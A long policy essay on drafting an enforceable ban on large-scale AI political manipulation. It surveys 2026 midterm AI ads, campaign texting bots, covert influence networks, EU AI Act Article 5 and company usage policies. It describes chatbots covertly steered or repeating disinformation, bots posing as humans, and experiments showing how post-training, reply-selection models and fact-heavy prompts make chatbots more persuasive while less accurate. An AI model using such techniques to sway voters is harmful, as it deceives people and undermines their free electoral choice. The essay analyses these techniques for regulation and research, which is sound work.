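# How to make a ban on large-scale AI political manipulation measurable and enforceable

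## What the ban is for and what it must leave alone

A ban on large-scale AI political manipulation would be a law, or an agreement between governments, that forbids anyone from using AI to sway large numbers of voters by underhand means. Former heads of state and Nobel laureates support the idea. Writing a ban that a court could apply is hard, because persuading voters is a politician's job, opponents routinely call that persuasion manipulation, and much of the AI now used in election campaigns does nothing that a sensible law would forbid.

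Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning or hides information they would need to judge the message. If a rival campaign tells a pensioner that the incumbent voted to cut pensions, and gives the date of the vote, it is persuading. Most people would call it manipulation if the campaign's software sent the same message while posing as a friendly neighbour online.

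Definitions of manipulation differ at the edges, and a ban has to pick one. Tone is not a reliable test. In the experiments behind the American Enterprise Institute's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, chatbots persuaded people most when they stayed calm and filled their arguments with factual claims, whether or not those claims were accurate. An official reading the transcript would see what looks like a well-informed argument.

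Lawmakers also have to decide whom the ban applies to. A provider is the company that develops an AI model or offers it to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer is whoever puts a model to use, such as a campaign running a chatbot. A provider that hosts its own model can monitor how deployers use it and cut them off. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run it without the developer's oversight. A ban that relied only on providers would therefore miss deployers who run open-weight models themselves.

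### Four uses of AI in politics

A news story about "AI in the election" may concern any of four activities, and they call for different treatment.

A campaign may use AI openly. Early in 2026, Texas voters saw a 40-second clip in which Senator John Cornyn dances with Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat running for his seat. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general and Cornyn's challenger in the Republican primary, paid for it. The Deseret News (2026) called the clip obviously fabricated, and viewers didn't need a label to see that. A campaign may also use a chatbot that identifies itself as one to explain a candidate's tax plan.

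A campaign or group may instead hide its use of AI. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in an artificial voice resembling President Biden's. Days later, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls (Tuquero 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*).

A covert network is a set of accounts that pose as independent people but have a single operator, which may be a state or a firm for hire. The X accounts "Sue Williamson" and "Ricardo Abbott", for example, posed as pro-Russian Americans. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* traces them to a Kremlin-backed bot farm that the US Department of Justice disrupted in July 2024. The same article describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology firm, about a system of AI personas that profile their targets and adapt to them in real time. One dossier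 listed 117 members of the US Congress as targets. Because the documents are GoLaxy's own, they are good evidence of what it was building but weaker evidence that the system worked.

Lastly, an AI company or operator may engage in covert steering, which means secretly setting a chatbot to favour a political side or policy. The public saw how this could look in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Covert steering needs no fake accounts or advertising budget, since users come to the chatbot on their own.

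### What happened in the 2026 midterms

The best evidence of how common each of these has become comes from the US midterms, the congressional elections held halfway through a president's term. That evidence is clear for advertising and progressively less clear for the rest.

Campaigns went from almost no AI advertising in 2024 to a great deal of it in the 2026 midterms. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) lists at least 164 ads and $80 million in spending by 4 September, up from 33 ads and about $20 million in May. Five weeks later, the project had found 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a post-election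 total of $187 million, citing Poynter.

These are large sums, but AI ads remain a small part of campaigning. Campaigns and groups had spent just under $3 billion on ads for House, Senate and governors' races by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). Even the September figure for AI ads is less than 3% of that. The real share may well be higher, because the researchers can only count the AI ads they recognise.

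In the September count, 69% of the ads, accounting for 78% of the spending, carried no disclaimer about AI. By October, the share of ads without one was above 70%. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers found their ads partly by searching for disclaimers, which makes labelled ads easier to find.

That 70% shows that voters could not count on being told when AI was used. It is not a rate of manipulation, because the count includes everything from an AI-made handshake that replaces stock footage to a fabricated speech attributed to a real candidate. The missing labels also broke no federal rule, since none requires them.

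A ban on all AI advertising would also have fallen mostly on Republicans in 2026, and they would have had good grounds to call it partisan. Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the money in the October count. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, attributes this to the party's friendlier view of the technology.

Chatbots that talk with voters are newer, and the evidence on them is worse. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a human usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter answers. Convos, a firm that sells such a service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 had reached roughly half of its target of 100. Vector Political, a competitor, reported 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations so far that year. According to a partner at the firm,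 5–10% of people reply, and 10–20% of those continue for ten texts or more. At those rates, texting 1,000 people would produce between 5 and 20 conversations of that length.

All of these figures come from companies with a product to sell. Their clients prefer to stay out of the news, and nobody has counted how many campaigns use such bots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the number is growing and that the bots mostly listen to voters but sometimes try to persuade them. One Republican operative told Axios, for *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), that AI agents that phone voters to win them over were on the horizon.

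There is no rate for covert networks, because the successful ones go undetected, but there are known cases. On 20 October, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, according to Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it.

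Google and Microsoft do not seem to have intended any of this. A chatbot can give slanted or false political answers without anyone having set it to, so a slanted answer is weak evidence that someone has broken a ban on covert steering. Haines, who studies chatbot answers for campaigns, told WTOP for *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) that the same question asked in different languages draws on different sources and gets different answers.

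The stakes are still real because people are asking chatbots about politics. Haines reports that canvassers who used to hear about viral posts now hear what ChatGPT said. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* cites a study that found people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions every week. However, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned the study and an AI-marketing company conducted it, and neither is disinterested. No one outside the companies knows how many providers secretly steer their chatbots.

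### Who wants a ban, and who does not

The most prominent appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, led by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a think tank. More than 300 public figures have signed it. It names "large-scale manipulation of individuals" among the dangers of AI and urges governments to agree on binding prohibitions by the end of 2026.

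Its examples of possible prohibitions include one on "large-scale superhuman persuasion". This would forbid deploying AI systems that can be shown to persuade better than human experts, if somebody uses them to manipulate large numbers of people at once, for instance in an influence operation aimed at an election.

This states the worry clearly but has serious gaps as a rule. Enforcing it would require a test comparing the machine with human experts, and a court would have to accept the result. A bot that argued no better than a volunteer, but did so with two million people at once, would be legal. The rule also doesn't define "manipulate" or put a number on "large". The organisers offer it only as an illustration, though, endorse no particular line, and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Another of their examples, a prohibition on systems that deceive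 users into believing they are talking to a human, is much closer to something an official could apply.

Legislators have so far pursued narrower bans. In June 2026 Senator Jeff Merkley and four colleagues introduced the U.S. Congress' *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026), a bill "to prohibit the distribution of false AI-generated election media". According to the sponsor's summary, the Office of Senator Merkley's *FAIR Elections Act*, the prohibition covers people who knowingly spread false AI content to stop others from voting, for instance by giving the wrong polling date. It would not cover lies about a candidate or a covert network that spread only opinions. The University of Ottawa's *AI in The Ballot Box* goes further and recommends that governments prohibit misleading AI-generated content in elections generally. Several US states have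 passed or proposed bans on political deepfakes. In Balderree (2026), *Prohibiting AI Election Interference*, a Utah state senator outlines one that would apply for the 45 days before a vote.

The most powerful opponent is the Trump administration, although its objection is to AI regulation in general. The Regulatory Review reports that the Department of Justice set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, including those that make bots identify themselves. In March the White House recommended against creating any new federal body to write AI rules.

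Constitutional lawyers have a narrower objection based on the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. It also covers anonymous political speech, and courts have been sceptical of disclosure requirements that might frighten people out of speaking.

Others think the tools are good for democracy. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that AI makes campaigns more responsive and "helps campaigns do more with less". A University of Chicago paper on best practices says political chatbots "may not be inherently problematic" and might leave voters better informed, but it also warns that AI could manipulate people into voting for the wrong candidate or staying at home.

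Ace Parsi's campaign lends this view some support. Parsi, a Democrat running an uphill race for the House in West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI", and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people do not want. His campaign still used AI texting to make voters feel heard. It is hard to see what public interest a law would serve by stopping him. Even this use carries real risks. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that a campaign's chatbot may give voters false information or make promises the candidate never approved. These risks justify holding the campaign responsible for what its bot says, but not forbidding the bot.

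### Why "large-scale" matters

In a free country, the law mostly leaves alone someone who stands on a street corner all day playing on the fears of passers-by. Why should it treat software that does the same thing differently?

The usual answer is that software removes limits that cost and labour used to impose, so nobody had to write them into law. The midpoint of Vector Political's estimate is 25,000 conversations. If each took a volunteer ten minutes, together they would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Convos promises a reply within 30 seconds, in any language, to everyone at once.

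This argument needs qualifying, because cheap mass propaganda existed before chatbots. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has warned that bot farms reach wide audiences very quickly even with little time or money, while The Regulatory Review calls traditional bot farms labour-intensive. Both can be right, because posting the same slogan from a thousand accounts was always cheap, although the repetition exposed the accounts. Giving each account a believable character that replies to people used to require human labour, but AI can now do this work.

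Scale is not an offence in itself. A television advertisement reaches millions, but everybody sees the same one, including the other side and the press, who can answer it. When software holds 25,000 private conversations and tailors each one to the listener, only the operator sees them all. That is the best reason to treat automated conversation at scale as a separate problem, even if each conversation is no more persuasive than one with a human.

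### Three demands on the ban

A workable ban has to meet three demands. The first is that a breach must be defined by things people can observe, such as a bot claiming to be human, a missing label, or the number of voters who received a message. People can't observe superhuman skill at persuasion in the same way. The FAIR Elections Act depends on intent, which prosecutors do sometimes prove, but often from documents that surface long after the vote.

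The ban must also spare ordinary campaigning, which is often silly, exaggerated or unkind. It should allow Parsi's text messages and the clip of Cornyn dancing with Crockett. A harder case is one of Paxton's later advertisements, which showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. Whether the ban should cover that advertisement depends on which definition of manipulation it uses.

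Finally, an outsider must be able to check the facts. This is a separate requirement because some facts are observable only to the accused. PolitiFact could report that one group's AI ads against Talarico had appeared on Facebook screens roughly 1.4 million times because Meta, which owns Facebook, keeps a public library of advertisements. For the texting bots, NPR had to rely on what the vendors chose to tell it. If a company changes its chatbot's hidden instructions a month before an election, the record of who made the change and when is on the company's own servers.

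## Choosing what the ban forbids: concealment, technique, falsehood or effect

Drafters can choose among four kinds of test, and their choice determines what an outsider has to check. A concealment test forbids hiding who is speaking, whom they speak for, or that an AI is steering the conversation. A technique test forbids listed methods, such as false urgency or playing on fear. A falsehood test forbids false statements of fact, either in general or on listed matters such as how to vote. An effect test forbids influence that changes, or is likely to change, people's beliefs, their votes or the overall result by a stated amount.

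A liar with a fake name would fail most of these tests, so easy cases don't help much in choosing between them. It is harder to say whether the chatbot in this example is manipulative. Before a city's referendum on a new rail line, a website offers a chatbot that answers voters' questions about the line. The chatbot identifies itself as an AI and says only true things, but it mentions only facts that favour the line, and the website doesn't disclose that the construction firm hoping to build the line is paying for it.

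### Hidden influence and faulty states of mind

*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator exploits some weakness in how a person makes decisions, and the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. The rail chatbot seems to fit this definition. The construction firm chooses what a voter finds when she puts ten questions to the chatbot, while she thinks she is doing research. The firm is relying on her tendency to treat a fluent answer as a complete one.

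The usual objection is that plenty of manipulation happens in the open. A mother tells her son that she will spend Christmas alone again if he goes skiing. He knows what she is doing, and he cancels the trip. A political campaign that texts a woman every evening to remind her that the neighbours can look up whether she voted also hides nothing from her. Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that this is pressure rather than manipulation. That may be right as philosophy, but a ban that used their definition would not cover the texts.

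Robert Noggle's account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) covers cases of open manipulation. For Noggle, a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong, for example by getting them to believe more than the evidence supports, or to feel guilt or fear out of proportion to its object. The mother manipulates her son if he has nothing to feel guilty about, whether or not he sees through her.

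This also accounts for honest appeals to fear, which would count as manipulation if manipulation meant working on people's emotions. A doctor who frightens a smoker with the facts about lung cancer picks those facts because they are frightening, but the fear fits the danger, so the doctor has not manipulated the smoker.

Noggle's account is the better of the two for sorting cases, but it would be harder for a regulator to apply. It defines manipulation by the manipulator's own standards, so a campaigner who spreads a groundless panic that he shares does not count as manipulating anyone. An official would therefore have to find out what the campaign believed. Even if the law dropped the reference to the manipulator's own standards, somebody would still have to decide, for example, how much fear an opponent's hospital plan deserves, which is one of the questions voters decide in an election.

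### Forbidding a hidden speaker

Under a concealment test, the enforcer checks who paid for the chatbot, who controls the account, and whether the required notice appeared on the screen. Contracts, bank records and server logs can establish these facts, so the enforcer doesn't have to prove what anyone thought. Officials can also apply the test without judging the message, which makes it hard to use against one party, more so than the other tests.

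The rail chatbot fails the test, but it would pass if the website added one line naming the construction firm. The test's main weakness is that the firm could then keep giving voters the same one-sided selection of facts. How much this matters depends on whether people discount a message once they know who is behind it, which only experiments can show.

The test also catches people with decent reasons to hide their identity. Hamilton, Madison and Jay argued for the US Constitution under the name "Publius". An employee who runs a small campaign bot against her employer's favourite candidate might want the same protection.

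### Forbidding methods

Under a technique test, the enforcer checks transcripts for anything on a list of banned techniques, such as inventing deadlines or claiming that everyone on the street is voting yes. Researchers can do this kind of marking, and Google DeepMind has tested models for manipulative conduct. A provider could run thousands of trial conversations to find problems before release. The test also covers open manipulation, which disclosure would not fix.

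The list of banned techniques has to be narrow enough to spare politicians, who routinely appeal to fear and group loyalty and describe the next election as the most important of our lifetime. A list limited to clear abuses, such as invented deadlines, would mostly ban lying, while one that added fear and urgency would ban ordinary campaign speeches. Either list would also miss the calm, fact-heavy style that persuaded people most in the experiments the American Enterprise Institute described.

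The rail chatbot uses no false urgency or threats. A drafter could cover it by adding "selective presentation of facts" to the list of forbidden techniques, but that would also ban nearly every campaign leaflet.

### Forbidding false statements

To enforce a ban on falsehood, the enforcer compares a statement with the record. This is easy for voting procedures because an election office publishes the polling date and the list of acceptable identity documents. Few people think anyone has a legitimate interest in misstating them. Courts also already decide questions of truth in fraud and libel cases.

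Claims about subjects other than voting procedures are harder to check against an established record. Whether a tax plan "would cost families $2,000" depends on which families and which forecast, and the incumbent government may well have appointed the official who decides. Chatbots also state falsehoods that nobody chose to tell. A ban limited to people who knowingly lie would miss these, but removing that limit would punish a careful campaign for its software's mistakes.

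A ban on falsehoods would not cover the rail chatbot, however broadly legislators defined falsehood. This is a serious gap, because anyone with a decent research budget can find enough facts to argue either side of most questions.

### Forbidding results

Only an effect test directly targets people's worry that software might swing an election. It would also cover any method, including those nobody has invented yet. To apply it, the enforcer needs to compare people who used the chatbot with similar people who did not.

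But good arguments also change minds, so a ban based only on effect would cover a chatbot that persuaded a million people with a sound case. It would also miss a liar who persuaded nobody. An effect test therefore needs a second test to identify objectionable influence.

The effect may also never be proved. In a doctoral thesis on political bots and EU law, Yardimci (2025) notes that researchers in several disciplines have studied how such bots affect elections but have not established an effect for certain. A ban based on effect would be a bad law, even with a good aim, because people couldn't know in advance whether they were breaking it. The construction firm might use the same software in two cities and shift opinion by three percentage points in one and not at all in the other.

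### How the EU combined the tests

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, is the nearest thing to a general ban on AI manipulation now in force. It combines a technique test with an effect test and also requires harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the article began to apply, explain how the Commission interprets it, but courts don't have to follow that interpretation.

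The ban applies only if four conditions hold. Somebody must sell, supply or use an AI system; the system must use a forbidden technique; the technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect; and the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A plausible causal link must connect the technique, the distortion and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this link as a fifth condition and describes the whole threshold as high, with some highly subjective elements.

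The condition about selling or using is easy to meet. It covers providers and deployers, each within their own responsibilities, so the construction firm could not avoid the ban simply because another company built its chatbot.

The Act forbids subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive techniques but defines none of these terms. The European Commission takes subliminal techniques to be those that work outside awareness, such as images shown too briefly to notice. It takes deceptive techniques to be those that present false or misleading information. Manipulative ones, in its view, are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting biases and weaknesses. This last definition gives enforcers little help, because a technique test is supposed to replace the vague term "manipulation" with specific things to look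 for, and this one still requires them to identify manipulation.

To meet the distortion condition, a technique must aim to change behaviour materially, or actually do so, by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Because either the aim or the effect is enough, an enforcer doesn't have to prove intent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's first proposal covered only intended distortion. The article now also covers a system that learned manipulative behaviour in training without anyone intending it. But the Commission would not apply the ban if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took proper precautions.

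The European Commission's test for whether a technique impairs decisions comes from consumer law. The authority asks whether the technique is likely to impair the judgement of an average member of the targeted group, and it need not wait for the effect to happen. If messages are so personal that there is no average member, it can consider the effect on individuals. In consumer law the test is expressly not statistical, so nobody has to show that some percentage of people changed their behaviour.

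That makes the European test usable, but two officials could read the same transcripts, disagree about the average voter, and have no figure to settle the disagreement.

It does, however, give the EU some basis for acting against the rail chatbot. The EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead consumers if its presentation distorts their decision. The Commission also thinks an informed decision requires knowing the options and the risks and benefits of each. Few voters have ever met that standard, but the condition requires only that the system left them appreciably worse placed to decide.

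### Where lawful persuasion begins

The article doesn't apply to what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. A persuader is open about what the system is for, gives relevant and accurate information, and lets people weigh it. Persuaders may appeal to emotion as well as reason, so the article doesn't prohibit an honest warning that a hospital will close. A manipulator mostly works covertly and gains at the other person's expense.

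This distinction suits commerce better than elections. The European Commission expects persuasion to align the interests of both parties, as a fair sale does. But a candidate who wins over a reluctant voter benefits even if the voter does not.

Complying with other laws counts in the persuader's favour. For example, the EU's regulation on political advertising requires advertisers to disclose political ads and to get explicit consent before using personal data to target them online. So although Article 5 contains no separate concealment test, disclosure matters a good deal in telling persuasion from manipulation. The construction firm would struggle to call its chatbot lawful persuasion because it hid its role. But disclosure isn't a complete defence, since the Commission accepts that a labelled chatbot can sometimes still distort decisions.

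### Whether a changed vote is a "significant harm"

The firm would probably escape the ban anyway, because of the harm condition. The main harms on the Commission's list are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a person who votes yes instead of no suffers none of these. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that automated profiling for political targeting could have a "significant effect" on citizens, the phrase used in EU data protection law, without doing them significant harm.

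The opposing view has some support. The European Commission accepts that individual harms may combine with broader harms to society, and protecting democracy is one of the Act's stated aims. The Commission also considers how many people are affected and whether the damage is reversible. Reversibility matters here because an election result lasts for years and a rail line lasts much longer.

It is hard to say who suffered the harm. If the harm is that the yes side won, the authority is ruling that the no side should have won, and no regulator should decide that. If the harm is the loss of free choice, the harm condition adds nothing to the distortion condition, and courts are reluctant to treat part of a law as redundant. The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, which means legislators generally chose to regulate such systems rather than forbid them.

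The strongest case for harm is a voter who loses her vote, whichever side she supports, because a chatbot told her the wrong polling day. Even that loss is neither medical nor financial, so it fits the Commission's list of harms poorly. A changed vote is probably not a significant harm under the present text. A drafter who wants to protect elections should either name the harm explicitly or omit the significant-harm condition.

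The Commission could have cleared this up with a worked example. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* criticises the guidelines for lacking a direct focus on elections and concrete election examples. The criticism is fair, since the guidelines' examples cover scams, risky toys and predatory loans. They mention elections mostly in passing, for instance as a sensitive setting where a provider has less excuse for a chatbot's invented answers.

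No court appears to have ruled on Article 5(1)(a) either. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but no case under the article appears to have become public by early December.

Legislators did reopen Article 5 in 2026, but for a different purpose. The package, which received its last approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), added bans on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

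Those bans are still useful to drafters because they describe an output that an official can look at. A provider breaks them if making such images is the system's purpose, or if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators could take the same approach to banning chatbots that give out false polling dates.

The European Commission is addressing elections themselves through a separate law, the Digital Services Act. In November 2026 it opened a consultation on draft revised guidelines for the largest platforms and search engines, which it announced in *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*.

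### The bans AI companies already impose

Campaigns that use commercial models must already follow the providers' usage policies, which forbid some political uses. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use different tests and would treat the rail chatbot differently.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mainly prohibits concealment. Users may not "intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of content meant to influence public opinion, a rule the rail chatbot breaks. They also may not run fake personas, send voters mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin, or plant material of disguised origin where search engines and AI systems will pick it up. Consumer-facing chatbots must disclose that they are AI. The policy also prohibits false or misleading information about candidates, policies and voting. It forbids products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to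 distort behavior by impairing decision-making", which is close to Article 5 without the harm condition.

Over about two and a half years, Anthropic has gone from banning campaigning to banning deceit in campaigning. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) barred users from promoting any candidate, party, issue or position. The version that took effect in September 2025 was narrower but still barred targeting voters based on personal profiles. The current policy has neither rule. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates it to 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms.

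OpenAI still bans a large part of political campaigning. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. A campaign may use ChatGPT to write internal memos or draft a speech that a person will give, but not to write texts to voters, tailor messages to individuals (even if a human reviews each one) or run a public chatbot.

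This rule fits none of the four tests, because it forbids even honest uses. The rail chatbot would break it even if it displayed the construction firm's name in large type. Ace Parsi's texting in West Virginia would also break it if his supplier used OpenAI's models. OpenAI presents the limits as a way to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. The rule is simple to apply, and a private company can adopt such a blunt rule more easily than a legislature can.

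OpenAI's written rules on political campaigning are inconsistent. Bernard (2026) points out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that the company's formal policy bans "any use" for political campaigning, while its election statement suggests that campaigns may use its products in some ways. Customers can tolerate this because OpenAI decides which version it enforces, but if a law were equally inconsistent, a defendant would use that in court to contest the case.

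Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* comes closest to a falsehood test with an intent requirement. It forbids misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes, undisclosed impersonation, and passing off AI output as purely human work, but only when the user does these things "in order to deceive". Google may make exceptions when the public benefit is large enough. The policy would probably allow the rail chatbot, because its facts are true, it discloses that it is an AI, and Google's list of forbidden deceptions doesn't mention sponsors.

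A firm that loses its account with one provider can therefore try another. Bernard found no clear election policy at all at xAI.

Private enforcement has another limit, which particularly affects the concealment test. Anthropic can monitor what a customer's chatbot writes and can warn, suspend or cut off the customer, but it has no easy way to find out that a construction firm is paying the customer's bills. An election regulator with the power to demand records can get the invoice, but it can read the conversations only if somebody has kept them.

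## Measuring how far one AI conversation moves people

An official enforcing an effect test would have to show that a chatbot changed people's minds, and by how much. Researchers can already measure this for a single conversation, and since 2025 have done so with tens of thousands of people. Their results settle some disputes about how to write a ban and give strong reasons not to ban persuasiveness itself.

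### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose a city council wants to know whether the rail chatbot changes people's minds. The council would learn little by asking the chatbot's users what they think of the line, because people who look up a rail line may already have favoured it.

Random assignment removes this problem. Researchers recruit, say, 2,000 people and ask each how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that the city should build the line. A computer randomly picks half of them to talk with the rail chatbot. The other half, the control group, talk with a chatbot about something unrelated, such as recycling. Then everyone answers the question again. If average agreement rises from 50 to 60 in the first half and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the chatbot's effect is 8 points. The control group's 2-point rise is subtracted because it comes from chatting with a machine and answering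 the same question twice.

To find out whether the change lasts, researchers ask the same people the question again weeks or months later. Many also preregister their studies, publishing their analysis plan before collecting data so that they can't pick the most striking comparison afterwards.

Points on this scale measure how strongly people agree, not their share of the vote. If 1,000 opponents of the line all move from 30 to 38, average agreement rises by 8 points, but all of them still oppose it. Other researchers measure, in percentage points, how many people support a policy or take action on it. If a law set a limit of "five points" without defining the unit, a court would have to guess which kind was meant.

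### How far opinions move

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest of these studies. In it, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 UK adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee. In the average set-up, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points.

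Part of the effect comes from the conversation itself. People who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved 6.1 points, about three fewer than those who talked with it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. But a three-point gap is easy to miss without a very large sample, so the *Science* result is safer to rely on.

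Opinions about famous politicians move less. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a bot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, which also published the study, puts the shift at around 2–3 points. People who initially supported the other candidate moved about 2–4 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. One of the researchers, David Rand, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads.

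Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points (Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025)). The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

Similar bots moved people by two or three points in one contest and by more than ten in another. Under an effect test, a regulator could not certify a model from a single test, because the result depends on the issue and the audience as well as the model.

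The effects also fade. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the longest follow-up, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations, by which time an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. They had not preregistered this follow-up, but the drop is large enough to leave little doubt that the effect faded. Because of this fading, a conversation in the last week of a campaign matters far more than one months earlier.

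### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Post-training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. It is the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a huge body of text. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power in training adds about 1.6 points of persuasion, but two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their post-training. A law that covered only the largest models, which few companies can afford to build, could therefore miss smaller models that are also persuasive.

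Someone can deliberately make a chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model selected one. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the open-weight models they tested.

The smallest of them, Llama 3.1 8B, has about a fiftieth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the largest Llama. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, according to the study's preprint (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A ban that applied only to models above a certain size would not have covered it.

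The small model had help from a version of GPT-4o, which picked its replies. The method also needs thousands of conversations, each with a record of how far it changed the participant's views. The UK AI Security Institute, which backed this research, does not allow its researchers to share such transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. These obstacles would hinder someone acting alone, but a government or a well-funded firm could overcome them.

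Tailoring messages to the individual adds much less persuasive power than its reputation suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models details such as a participant's age, party and reasons for their view, which increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Rules against tailoring, such as the one in OpenAI's campaign policy, may protect privacy but would probably do little to make a chatbot less persuasive.

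The instructions given to the model matter more. The researchers compared eight, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's own moral values. The most effective was to provide facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

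The information instruction has not made every newer model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to newer models and measured the share of people who changed sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, while GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. Averaged over all the models, the instruction made no clear difference. The experiments on human experts still support the information account, so information seems to cause much of the change in opinion, though not with every model.

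The main reason not to cap persuasiveness is that a cap could lead chatbots to give voters fewer facts. If a law banned any chatbot that moved opinion by more than ten points, that would be the easiest way to make many models comply.

### Why accuracy falls as persuasion rises

The claims AI systems make in these conversations are not always accurate. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check more than 466,000 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information to persuade people, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

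A chatbot that combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average set-up.

The evidence suggests that false claims don't make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The falsehoods look like a by-product of instructing a model to produce a great many facts, because it seems to run short of true ones and then produce false ones.

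A falsehood test that made a campaign keep its chatbot accurate would only slightly reduce the chatbot's persuasive power on an ordinary policy question. The test would therefore put little burden on honest campaigners, but it would also leave most of the persuasion in place. Legislators cannot rely on voters to notice false claims either. In the study of human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt that the persuader had made things up.

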